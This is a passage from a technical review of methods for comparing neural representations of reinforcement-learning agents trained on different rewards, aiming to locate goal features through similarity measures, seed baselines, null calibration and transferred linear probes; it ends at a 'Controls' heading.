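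Regression R² and Procrustes d² use variance without squaring it, so they show the private feature about nine times more clearly than CKA does when the shared features have high variance. R² is 0.990 in the first case and 900/901 ≈ 0.9989 in the second, and d² is 2/101 in the first and 2/901 in the second, but the second-case values are still very close to a perfect match.

The choice of states also affects the private feature's variance. A feature that equals 1 in one state out of a hundred and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.01. Choosing states so that it equals 1 half the time raises the variance to 0.25. Choosing states this way could make the goal feature easier to find, but the experimenter would already need some idea of the goal.

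Ding and colleagues found the same weakness in a real network. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the measured difference between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the difference between networks trained from different seeds. CKA detected the damage only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected it after they had deleted about 85%, when the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70%. The experiment varied seeds and deletions and did not involve rewards.

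Similarity scores also have sampling error. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) bounds how far kernel alignment, the uncentred version of CKA, can exceed its true value when computed from n randomly drawn states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most √((32/n) log(2/δ)). Guaranteeing an excess under 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 1.2 million states. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real scores may settle with far fewer. But states along one trajectory depend on each other, so they give less information than the same number of independent draws.

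### What the seed baseline has to contain

The baseline requires several agents per reward. For *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) train classifiers in groups of five. Models within a group differ only by seed, and the groups differ in a known way, such as the proportion of random labels, shortcuts in the data or augmentation. A good measure should give higher similarity within groups than between them. Using the same design with agents grouped by reward would give the experiment that the comparison argument needs.

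The number of seeds limits how strong the evidence from such a design can be. With three agents per reward, there are ten ways to split the six agents into two groups of three, so the true split would give the largest gap between within-group and between-group scores by luck one time in ten. With five agents per reward, there are 126 splits, so the chance falls to one in 126.

Results from three seeds can mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning on two reward objectives, accuracy and faithfulness, with three seeds each, and computed a behavioural measure called the dependence gap. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for accuracy (average 0.029) and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for faithfulness (average 0.084). The accuracy runs alone span 0.18, which is larger than the difference between the two averages, and one of them is negative. This is one of the few relevant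 studies that varied the reward, but it measured behaviour, and representations may be more or less stable across seeds.

Some measures fail the basic test of finding networks trained from different seeds similar. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same architecture from different initialisations. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), whose score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation, picked it at most 10.6% of the time in its basic forms. Because CCA ignores variance, it would give the private goal feature the same weight as every other feature, but it also gives that weight to small, seed-specific features, which lowers its accuracy. On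 Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure did better than chance. Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks are more similar to each other, so scores from networks of different sizes need correcting before comparison.

In reinforcement learning, different seeds can lead to different policies, and *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that the agreement between agents' representations may depend on the policies they reached. Seeds may even lead to different goals, such as the red cell for one agent and the wall for another. The difference between those agents would then count as seed noise, and a goal difference would have to be larger to stand out from it. Moving the red cell and watching where each agent goes would catch this case before the agents are put in the same baseline group.

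### When function and representation come apart

So far we have assumed that networks that do the same thing have similar representations, apart from noise. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. They study two-layer linear networks, where the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer to Qh and leaves the output unchanged.

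Suppose two networks, each with two hidden units, copy the inputs x₁ and x₂ to their two outputs, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. One network stores (x₁, x₂) in its hidden units. The other stores (10x₁, x₂) and multiplies the first unit by 0.1 at the output. Their outputs are identical for every input, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.71. Conversely, the two cart controllers can share the same hidden estimate x̂ and apply different gains, so their representations match perfectly while their behaviour differs.

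Braun and colleagues characterise all the solutions that reach the lowest possible training error. In general, these solutions can arrange inputs in the hidden layer almost arbitrarily, and they demonstrate this by making the points form an elephant. The exceptions are solutions that minimise either the sum of squared weights or the squared hidden activations plus the squared readout weights. Within each of these two types, the training data fully determine how similar every pair of inputs is in the hidden layer, and the hidden layers can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

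They also show that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such a solution, while robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not. Robustness to weight noise selects the networks with the smallest activations and readout weights, because noise on a readout weight is multiplied by the hidden activation it reads, and noise on an input weight is multiplied by the readout weights that follow. In the two-unit example, the leading part of the damage is proportional to a² + 1/a² + 2, where a is the scale of the first unit, so it rises from 4 when a = 1 to about 102 when a = 10.

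In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks move among equally good solutions and then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The R² depended mainly on the types of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. They also trained a nonlinear network to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Its representation reflected the task, but they could rearrange its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set.

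The exceptions support the comparison argument only partly. Suppose agent A's single output depends only on x₁ and agent B's only on x₂. In the solutions with the smallest weights, A's hidden layer contains only multiples of x₁ and B's only multiples of x₂, so their CKA is 0 if the inputs are independent. We can trust these networks' representations to reflect their function, but there is no shared part to remove, because each network keeps only what its own task requires. They would share more if both had to produce several outputs that depended on the same inputs.

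Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a related conclusion without assuming linear networks. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task T if neither adds anything about T once we know the other:

I(Z₂; T | Z₁) = I(Z₁; T | Z₂) = 0,

where I is conditional mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another given a third. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input in place of T. It implies functional similarity for every task that is a function of the input, but the reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can each keep everything the task needs and discard different irrelevant variables.

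Suppose two agents with the same reward see their position, the colour of the floor and the time of day, and only position affects the reward. One agent represents position and colour, and the other represents position and time. If the three variables are independent and have equal variance, the linear CKA between the two representations is 0.5, even though both agents behave perfectly, because one represents colour and the other represents time.

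Since no one can measure all the information in a representation, Almudévar and Ortega measure only "usable" information, which is what a chosen class of predictors can use. They fit a map from that class from each representation to the other and keep the lower R². Allowing more flexible maps can only raise the score, and across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, general linear maps with an offset always scored at least as high as rotations with scaling, which scored at least as high as rotations alone. Among the simple fully connected networks, linear CKA tracked the rotation-and-scaling score with an R² of 0.937. High representational similarity went with high functional similarity, but functional similarity was also often high when representational similarity was low. The comparisons varied architecture, layer and dataset, but none of the models were trained on a reward.

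### Finding which directions differ

These scores all reduce the comparison to a single number. One can't tell from a score of 0.99 whether the remaining 0.01 comes from a goal, the floor colour or numerical noise. Looking for a goal requires knowing which directions differ.

The simplest method is to reuse the regression, fitting the alignment map M that best predicts A's activations from B's, and keep the errors, E = X − YM. These errors are the residue on A's side. The principal components of E give the directions in A's activation space that vary across the chosen states and that B's activations cannot linearly predict. The largest rows of E correspond to the states where the prediction is worst. In the 100-feature example, given enough states, E contains exactly one direction, the goal feature, whether the shared features have variance 1 or 9. CKA, by contrast, rose from 0.990 to 0.9999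 between those two cases. Fitting M on some states and computing E on others keeps a flexible map from memorising the data.

Training another agent, A′, on A's reward from a different initialisation can help explain directions in A that B's representations don't predict. If the representations of A′ don't predict a direction either, it is probably specific to A's training run. If they do, A's reward is a better explanation.

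Real residues are harder to interpret than this example suggests. Kornblith and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different seeds and tested how well the second reproduced each principal direction of the first. Only the directions with the largest variance matched. In the 64-unit layer before the output, the networks shared about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The low-variance directions, where a low-variance goal feature would be, therefore differed between seeds even though both networks were trained on the same task.

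A map that is too flexible causes the opposite problem, because it can remove the difference in goals from the residue. If agent B has one unit for each cell of the corridor, a linear map can assign any number to each cell, including A's values. The residue is then zero, although A goes left and B goes right. More generally, if B's layer distinguishes all the states and the map can compute any function, the map can reproduce every feature of A that depends only on the current state, leaving no residue. A rotation is less flexible than a general linear map and leaves more in the residue, but some of the extra will be shared knowledge stored in a different format.

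Another approach is to compare only the directions that affect behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) fits a rotation for each network that puts the information controlling behaviour in a fixed block of coordinates. The experimenter runs the two networks on different inputs, replaces that block in one network's rotated activations with the block from the other, rotates the result back, and lets the receiving network continue. If the block holds the same variable in both networks, the receiving network should behave as if it had the other input's value for that variable. The experimenter does this in both directions and also within each network. A feature that correlates well between the networks but doesn't affect their behaviour doesn't raise the measured similarity.

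Grant applied the method to small networks that read a sequence of objects and then responded once per object, or with the count modulo 4, or with the count rounded to a multiple of 3. Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task, even though every task required tracking a quantity. Each network had at least 99.99% accuracy, so differences in counting ability don't explain the result. The experiments varied the task and the architecture, with two seeds for each variant. The networks learned to predict the next symbol instead of collecting reward.

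## Whether agents in the same environment learn the same features

A difference between two agents' networks can point to their goals only if the networks otherwise match. The comparison argument assumes they do, because both agents have to cope with the same environment. Researchers have tested related claims on vision models, language models, predictors of simulated physics and reinforcement-learning agents, but nearly always by varying something other than the reward, such as the architecture, training data or learning algorithm. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the assumption.

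### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more of the reality behind them as they become larger and more capable.

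Huh and colleagues took 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and dataset, and grouped them by how well they transferred to a range of other visual tasks. Within each group, they measured how much the models' lists of nearest neighbours overlapped, on average, over a set of photographs. The groups that transferred better had more overlap. Huh and colleagues then gave captions to language models and the matching Wikipedia pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

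"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers several explanations for why different networks learn similar representations, and one of them matters a great deal for agents. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer representations a network could learn. An agent trained on a single reward has only one task, so many different representations may work for it. In one of the paper's results, CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text, aligned with language models unusually well, but its alignment fell after fine-tuning on image classification, a narrower task.

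Huh and colleagues also point out that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so networks with different senses may share only some information about the world. Two agents with the same camera avoid this problem at the start of training, but they will receive different data if their rewards lead them into different rooms.

### Correcting similarity scores for chance

Some of the reported convergence turned out to come from the way the scores behave. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA gives unrelated networks a score well above zero when their layers are wide compared with the number of inputs. Any two lists of random numbers correlate a little by accident, and CKA adds up the squares of these accidental correlations over every pair of units. For two layers of d independent Gaussian units each, compared on n states,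 the chance score works out at about

d / (n + d).

With 64 units and 100 states, two unrelated layers would score 0.39. With 512 units and the same 100 states, they would score 0.84, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of a shared world model. With 64 units and 10,000 states, the chance score falls to 0.006.

Their correction, which they call null calibration, works with any similarity measure:

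1. Compute the score s with the rows of the two tables correctly matched, so that row i describes the same state in both.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, which destroys the match but leaves everything else about the two networks unchanged, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold c, so that about 5% of the scores lie above it.
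4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

If c is 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17, and a raw score of 0.39 becomes 0.

Comparing every pair of layers also inflates scores, because the best of many scores will be high by luck. Two networks with 6 layers each have 36 pairs, and two with 24 layers each have 576. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers of one network, take the best score over all pairs, and set the threshold from these best scores.

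Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mostly on the distances between close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they find little evidence that the overall geometry is converging.

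A comparison of agents needs both null calibration, which tests whether two networks are more alike than unrelated ones, and a seed baseline, which measures how alike two agents trained on the same reward usually are. Agents A and B could have a similarity score far above chance and still be much less alike than two agents trained on A's reward from different seeds.

Shuffling also assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but consecutive steps of an episode aren't. An agent standing in a corridor sees nearly the same picture one step later, so the two steps will be neighbours in any two networks that process pictures sensibly. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the groups. With agents, an experimenter could shuffle whole episodes of equal length instead of single steps, or draw states from many separate episodes.

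### Structure and distance

The contrast between local and global similarity is also confounded, because the measures used to draw it differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and records only which points are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that either difference could explain why the two measures behave differently after calibration.

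To separate them, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree of the inputs, the n − 1 links that connect all n points with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. On the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score exceeded chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. It also tracked mutual nearest neighbours closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. So the models do converge on some global structure, namely which points link the whole set together.

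They next made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight that depends on its length in the two networks:

weight = exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ).

The lengths are first rescaled so that the two networks are comparable. A small τ demands a close match in length.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score that remains | Global score that remains |
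|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The formula makes the scores drop as τ gets smaller. It is more informative that the tendency of larger models to match better also faded, at both the local and the global scale. You and colleagues conclude that the pattern of links converges much more than the distances do.

This makes it harder to find goals by comparing agents. Suppose again that agents A and B each have a unit that holds the agent's own value for each cell of the five-cell corridor. The minimum spanning tree of either unit links cells 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, so the trees match even though the agents value opposite ends. The difference in goals shows up only in the lengths of the links, since A's longest link is between cells 1 and 2 and B's is between cells 4 and 5. But such distances often fail to match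 between capable networks anyway.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to agents, because neither paper tested agents or rewards. Both compared vision models with language models, which differ in architecture, data, objective and type of input. Two agents that share an architecture and see the same pictures may match much more closely, in distances as well as in links.

### World models of the same environment

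*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the setting of the comparison argument, because it compares networks that all learned the dynamics of the same environment. The networks use a design called the DINO World Model. A frozen image encoder, trained beforehand on other data, turns each video frame into features. A second network, the predictor, takes the features of recent frames and the agent's actions and predicts the features of the next frame. Li and colleagues varied the encoder and kept the predictor's design fixed, with six transformer layers.

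They used seven encoders. Six were vision transformers: four sizes of DINOv2, plus SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, and MAE, which learned by reconstructing images. The seventh was ResNet18, an older convolutional network. They trained a predictor on each encoder in five simulated environments. Two involved navigation (PointMaze and Wall), one involved pushing an object (PushT), and two involved deformable materials (Rope and Granular).

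The reference was the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 after ten passes through the training data, because it planned best overall. Every other predictor was compared with it by measuring how much the nearest neighbours in their hidden layers overlapped on the same held-out trajectories. The predictors on the other DINOv2 encoders matched it best from early in training. Those on SigLIP and MAE started with less overlap, which increased during training in most environments. The ResNet predictor had the lowest overlap throughout.

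The encoders alone could have produced this match, since they already resemble one another before any predictor exists. To check, Li and colleagues measured the overlap between encoders, between predictors after one pass through the data, and between predictors after ten. The overlap was usually lower between one-pass predictors than between encoders, and it often rose again by the tenth pass. The predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders. In Rope and Granular, some became less like them even while they grew more like each other. This is good evidence that learning the dynamics itself made the predictors more alike.

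When Li and colleagues continued training to around 50 passes, the ranking of the models mostly held, but the scores rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and the environment. Using a different reference model changed the scores and some of the rankings, although ResNet remained distinct from the other models.

In PointMaze, ResNet's predictor had the lowest similarity score even though it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors on the three larger DINOv2 encoders. It planned badly in PushT (a success rate of 0.26) and Wall (0.30), which could suggest that it never learned the dynamics properly, but the PointMaze result counts against that explanation. Li and colleagues attribute the low similarity to architecture. If that's right, two networks can plan about equally well in the same environment and still represent its states differently.

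They also tested whether one predictor could use another's features. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through a small trained network (a form of model stitching) and measured how often the combination planned successfully. They left out ResNet because its features don't fit the format the other predictors use.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
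|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Before stitching, the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded at least 86% of the time in both environments, and the MAE predictor succeeded 88% of the time in PointMaze and 56% in Wall. Stitching reduced the success rate in PointMaze by anywhere from nothing to about a quarter, while in Wall two of the combinations failed almost completely. Li and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to MAE's weaker planning in Wall. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAE's last three layers worked tolerably there when they followed the early layers of either other model. The two combinations that failed passed MAE's early features to another model's late layers.

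None of these networks received a reward. At planning time, the system gets a picture of the desired outcome, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted end state has similar features. The goal is separate from the predictor, much as the target position g was separate from the estimator in the cart example. The results support the idea that networks trained to predict the same dynamics develop shared structure, at least if their architectures are similar. An agent trained only on reward has no such prediction target, so it may never build a model for the other agent's model to match.

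### When competence forces agents to share a model

Two theorems give conditions under which a network must recover the state or the dynamics of its environment, however it was trained. Both require the network to be competent at more than one task.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, study a network that has to classify a hidden point from noisy readings. The point has D coordinates. Each task draws a straight boundary through the space, and the network must report the probability that the point lies on one side of it. Vafidis and colleagues prove that a network that gets all of these probabilities right must encode the best estimate of the point itself, provided that

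- there are at least D tasks,
- the boundaries face enough different directions to cover all D dimensions, and
- the readings contain some noise.

For example, suppose a point on a plane has coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the first task is to decide whether x₁ is above 0. The network's estimate of x₁ is 0.1, with a remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.2. The probability that x₁ is positive is then Φ(0.1/0.2) = 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Anyone who knows the uncertainty can calculate the estimate of 0.1 from the probability of 0.69, so a correct probability reveals the estimated distance from the boundary. A second task about x₂ gives the second distance, and the two distances determine the estimated position of the point. Without noise, the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of each boundary the point is on.

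With only the first task, nothing requires the network to know x₂ at all.

With the usual sigmoid-like output functions, the network's internal state encodes the estimate approximately linearly. Two networks trained on different sets of tasks would therefore each contain a linear copy of the same point, and a linear map could align the copies. The theorem also allows for errors on the tasks. If these are independent and average zero, the resulting error in the estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. Vafidis and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in recurrent networks and transformers, where they varied the number of tasks. They trained each network on all its tasks together, using correct answers rather than rewards.

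The theorem by Richens and colleagues is the counterpart for agents. It implies that two agents competent at many multi-step goals must carry nearly the same information about the dynamics. If both are perfect on goals of depth 51, the probabilities recovered from them for a transition with a 50% chance differ by at most 0.2. The agents don't have to be good at every possible goal, because the proof uses only a small set.

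The guarantee is much looser for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the theorem allows each agent an error of about 0.02, so one agent could treat the event as impossible while another expects it 3% of the time. A rare accident that matters to only one agent may therefore appear only in that agent's model.

The theorem also doesn't specify how a network stores the information, so two networks could spread the same model over their layers in entirely different ways, much as the two implementations of the cart controller differed. Neither theorem applies to the pair of agents in the comparison argument, because each agent has a single narrow goal.

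### Agents that keep different parts of the same world

There is direct evidence that agents learning from reward alone can drop much of the state. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* describes a 3×3 grid with the reward in the rightmost column. A representation that predicts reward keeps more than one that only supports the best action, but it still merges the cells of each column and so discards the row. If a second agent's reward were in the top row, its reward-predicting representation would keep the row and discard the column. Row and column are uncorrelated across the nine cells, so the linear CKA between the two representations would be 0. Each representation would work well for its own reward, and together they would describe the grid completely, but they would have no feature in common.

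*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* reports something similar in a simulated jet engine. The engine wears slowly and also collects dust and deposits, called fouling, which hide the wear from the sensors. The agent can clear the fouling through maintenance. The simulator exposes the engine's true state, so the experimenters could check which parts of it an encoder had captured. An encoder trained with PPO tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. An encoder trained by self-supervised prediction on the sensor readings recovered the wear better but did not capture the fouling.

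The experimenters varied the training signal, not the reward, but their explanation would also apply to different rewards. If a policy keeps the information it must react to, an agent rewarded for avoiding engine failures might keep information about engine wear, while one rewarded for short-term output might not. Wear would then appear as a difference between the two agents, although it is a fact about the engine and not a goal.

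Even inside one agent, two networks can specialise. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share their early layers with agents that have a separate network for each. The agents played Procgen, a set of video games with many generated levels. Garcin and colleagues measured how much the features revealed about four things, using mutual information, and compared the separate networks with the shared one:

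| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The last row covers information about how one moment leads to the next, which one would expect to find in a world model. This information nearly vanished in the separate actor and more than quadrupled in the separate critic.

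Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest representation that lets an actor choose perfectly has two states, "accept" and "reject". Whether the current part is defective has no bearing on the next part, so this representation contains no information about what comes next. But the critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts are left, so its features at one step are closely related to its features at the next.

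Neither actors nor critics are therefore well suited to the comparison. Two separate actors may contain hardly any model of the dynamics to match. Two critics contain more, but they are trained to predict reward, so the reward affects their features directly. Critics also contain more information about which level they are in, and features that merely identify a training level belong neither to a general world model nor to a goal. The experimenters varied the architecture, the algorithm and the methods for training representations, and the difference between actor and critic appeared consistently in the algorithms and benchmarks they tested, even though each agent's actor and critic had the same environment, reward and stream of experience.

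### The same maze solved in two ways

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, kept the environment and reward fixed and varied the learning algorithm. They trained one network with DQN, the value-based method, and another with PPO. The maze was modelled on one from a study of mice, and the agent must make six two-way choices to reach the goal. Both networks saw the maze from above as an image and had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, differing only in their output layers. Both learned to solve the maze reliably.

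Halvagal and colleagues then asked which pairs of states each network represented as similar. They paired states in two ways. The simpler way pairs states that have the same best action. The other pairs states that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard formal description of an environment with rewards. Two states are equivalent in this sense if one can exchange states and relabel actions without changing any transition probability or reward.

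A 2×2 grid with the reward in the top-right corner shows the difference. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the reward swaps the top-left and bottom-right cells, and swaps "up" with "right". Nothing else about the problem changes, so the two cells are equivalent, and both are one step from the goal. But the best action is "right" from the top-left cell and "up" from the bottom-right cell.

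The networks sorted the maze in opposite ways. After training, DQN gave similar activations to states that were equivalent under the homomorphism, and much less similar ones to states that merely had the same best action. PPO did the reverse. (The measure was the cosine similarity between activations after centring.)

Halvagal and colleagues counted how many pairs of states were of both kinds, because the result would mean little if the two kinds mostly overlapped. Only 2.4% of all pairs were equivalent under the homomorphism, while 30% had the same best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also had the same best action. These make up about 1.5% of all pairs and 5% of the pairs with the same best action. PPO's grouping by action therefore can't be a side effect of the homomorphism. DQN's faint grouping by action probably is one, since most equivalent pairs happen to have the same best action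 in this maze.

DQN also reuses stored experience from earlier versions of its policy, whereas PPO learns from its current policy. To test whether this caused the difference, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third method, Deep SARSA(n), which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. They used a smaller maze with four choices, random starting positions and potential-based reward shaping, and retrained DQN and PPO on it for comparison. SARSA grouped states the way DQN did, so the quantity the network learns to output seems to matter more than how the agent collects data.

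The maze comparison used one DQN network and one PPO network, so on its own it couldn't rule out that the networks differed because of their random seeds. The SARSA result makes that less likely. So do weaker versions of the same pattern in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and the video game Pong, where mirrored positions served as a rough substitute for exact equivalence.

DQN's features seem to reflect the structure of the maze, but that may not make DQN the better choice for comparing agents with different goals. The definition of a homomorphism includes the reward, so moving the goal changes which states are equivalent. For example, a smaller maze with two left-or-right turns has four dead ends, LL, LR, RL and RR. If the goal is at LL, then RL and RR are interchangeable, because both lie on the wrong side of the first turn. If the goal moves to RL, the agent has to tell RL and RR apart,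 and LL and LR become interchangeable. Two DQN agents with these goals would therefore group the dead ends differently, even though they learned the same maze with the same algorithm. Halvagal and colleagues note that the equivalent states in their maze are also the ones a good encoding of the value function would group together, so their experiment can't show whether DQN learned the maze's layout or just the value of each place.

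The difference may also affect what an agent can do later. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, gave them a new output layer, and continued training on another. Over the first 20 million steps, earlier training tended to help DQN but mostly made no difference to PPO or harmed it. DQN did not benefit when it moved from Space Invaders, whose screen has left–right symmetry, to Pong, whose symmetry is top to bottom. They describe this as a correlation, and the games differ in their dynamics and rewards as well as their images.

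### What a comparison may assume

An experimenter who wants to treat the matched part of two agents as their shared world model has to ask what their training required them both to keep. The answer depends on how they learned:

| Training | What a successful network must keep | What it may drop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a separate actor, one reward | Whatever distinguishes states with different best actions | Everything else, including how states follow one another |
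| DQN or a separate critic, one reward | Whatever distinguishes states with different expected returns | Anything that doesn't affect its own return |
| Many multi-step goals given as inputs | Enough to determine the common transitions | Details of rare transitions |
| Prediction of future observations | Whatever helps the prediction | Variables that the predictor can ignore, as with fouling in the engine |

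The only information we can safely assume agents A and B both encode is the information both need. In the corridor, both value functions depend on which cell the agent is in, so accurate critics for A and B must both encode position, but their actors need not encode anything. In the 3×3 grid with one reward in a column and the other in a row, the agents don't need any of the same information.

Networks often keep more than they need, so the agents could share more than the table guarantees. How much more depends on factors such as the size of the initial weights, the architecture and the states visited in training. None of the experiments described here used agents that differed only in reward. A comparison of A with B should at least use the same algorithm and architecture, and compare actor with actor and critic with critic. Otherwise the differences that Halvagal, Garcin and their colleagues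 found could easily hide the effect of the reward.

Agents can also be given the same features by design. In the engine experiments, an encoder was trained once by self-supervised prediction and frozen, and a policy was then trained on top of it with PPO. This matched the reward of an agent trained entirely with PPO, recovered the wear better, and produced an encoder that could serve other tasks. If agents A and B shared such an encoder, every difference caused by the reward would lie in the layers above it. However, those layers could still learn further features of the world that only one of the agents needs. The findings also might not apply to agents trained from scratch on their rewards, which might represent their goals somewhere else.

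## Testing what one agent's probes find in another

Aligning two agents' activations reveals directions that differ between them, but not what those directions represent. With a linear probe, the experimenter first picks a quantity, such as the agent's position or expected return, then checks which agents' activations allow a linear predictor to recover it.

### The procedure

Suppose agents A and B train in the same environment with different rewards, and agent A′ trains with A's reward from a different random initialisation.

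1. Collect states and divide them, by whole episodes, into three sets. One is for fitting probes, one for fitting alignment maps and one for testing.
2. Label every state with its state variables (such as position), its value under reward A, its value under reward B, and the action each agent would choose there. In a small environment the values can be computed exactly. In a larger one, run the agent many times from each state and average the returns.
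3. Fit a probe on agent A for each label. If X holds A's activations, one row per state, the probe's prediction is Xw + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant.
4. On the second set of states, fit the alignment map M that best predicts A's activations from B's, so that X ≈ YM.
5. Apply A's probes to B's mapped activations. The prediction is YMw + c, so Mw works as a probe on B, although it has never seen a label for B's activations.
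6. Fit a fresh probe directly on B as well. It is the best linear predictor available, so the transferred probe can beat it only through sampling error. If the fresh probe does much better, B encodes the quantity but the map lost it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, transferred a linear classifier from one network to another in much this way. Their networks learned to predict parts of the same scenes from different camera views, so they differed in viewpoint rather than reward. They warn that a transfer can fail if the map doesn't work on new states, if inverting it magnifies errors, or if the probe relies on features that the map doesn't preserve. The last is the main worry with goals, because a goal feature may vary too little to affect how the map is fitted. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) raises the same doubt about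 language models. Its probes transferred better within a model family than between families, but even a map with high overall similarity may have missed the directions the probes read.

The comparison argument predicts this pattern of scores:

| Network | State variables | Value under reward A | Value under reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | high | high | low |
| Agent A′ | high | high | low |
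| Agent B | high | low | high |

The chosen actions should follow the value columns. However, some of the high scores are guaranteed. A critic's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so a linear probe on that layer will always find the agent's own value estimate. The informative cells are those that test one agent's network for the other agent's reward.

### Reading off a value the agent never learned

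Agent A in the five-cell corridor earns reward only in cell 1. Suppose its network has one unit per cell, and only the unit for the current cell is active. A probe with weights 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 on those units outputs the value of each cell under reward B, which is given in cell 5, even though agent A never saw reward B. As with alignment maps, a linear function of this code can assign any number to any cell, so a probe can recover any value that depends only on position.

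Other codes give different scores. The table shows the R² of the best linear probe when all five cells are equally common.

| What the network stores | Value, reward in cell 1 | Value, reward in cell 5 | Value, reward in cell 3 | A random number for each cell (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position as a single number | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only agent A's own value | 1 | 0.985 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

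In the bottom row, the network stores only how good each cell is for agent A, yet a probe recovers B's value almost perfectly by flipping the sign. The zero for cell 3 is just as misleading. The value of a reward in the middle rises and then falls along the corridor, so a linear function of position can't fit it, even though the network encodes the agent's position exactly.

A low score can also mean that the agent discarded part of the state. In the 3×3 grid, if an agent keeps only the column, a probe can't recover the value of a reward that depends on the row. The table would then show the predicted pattern because the agent lacks the row coordinate, not because it lacks a goal.

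### Controls

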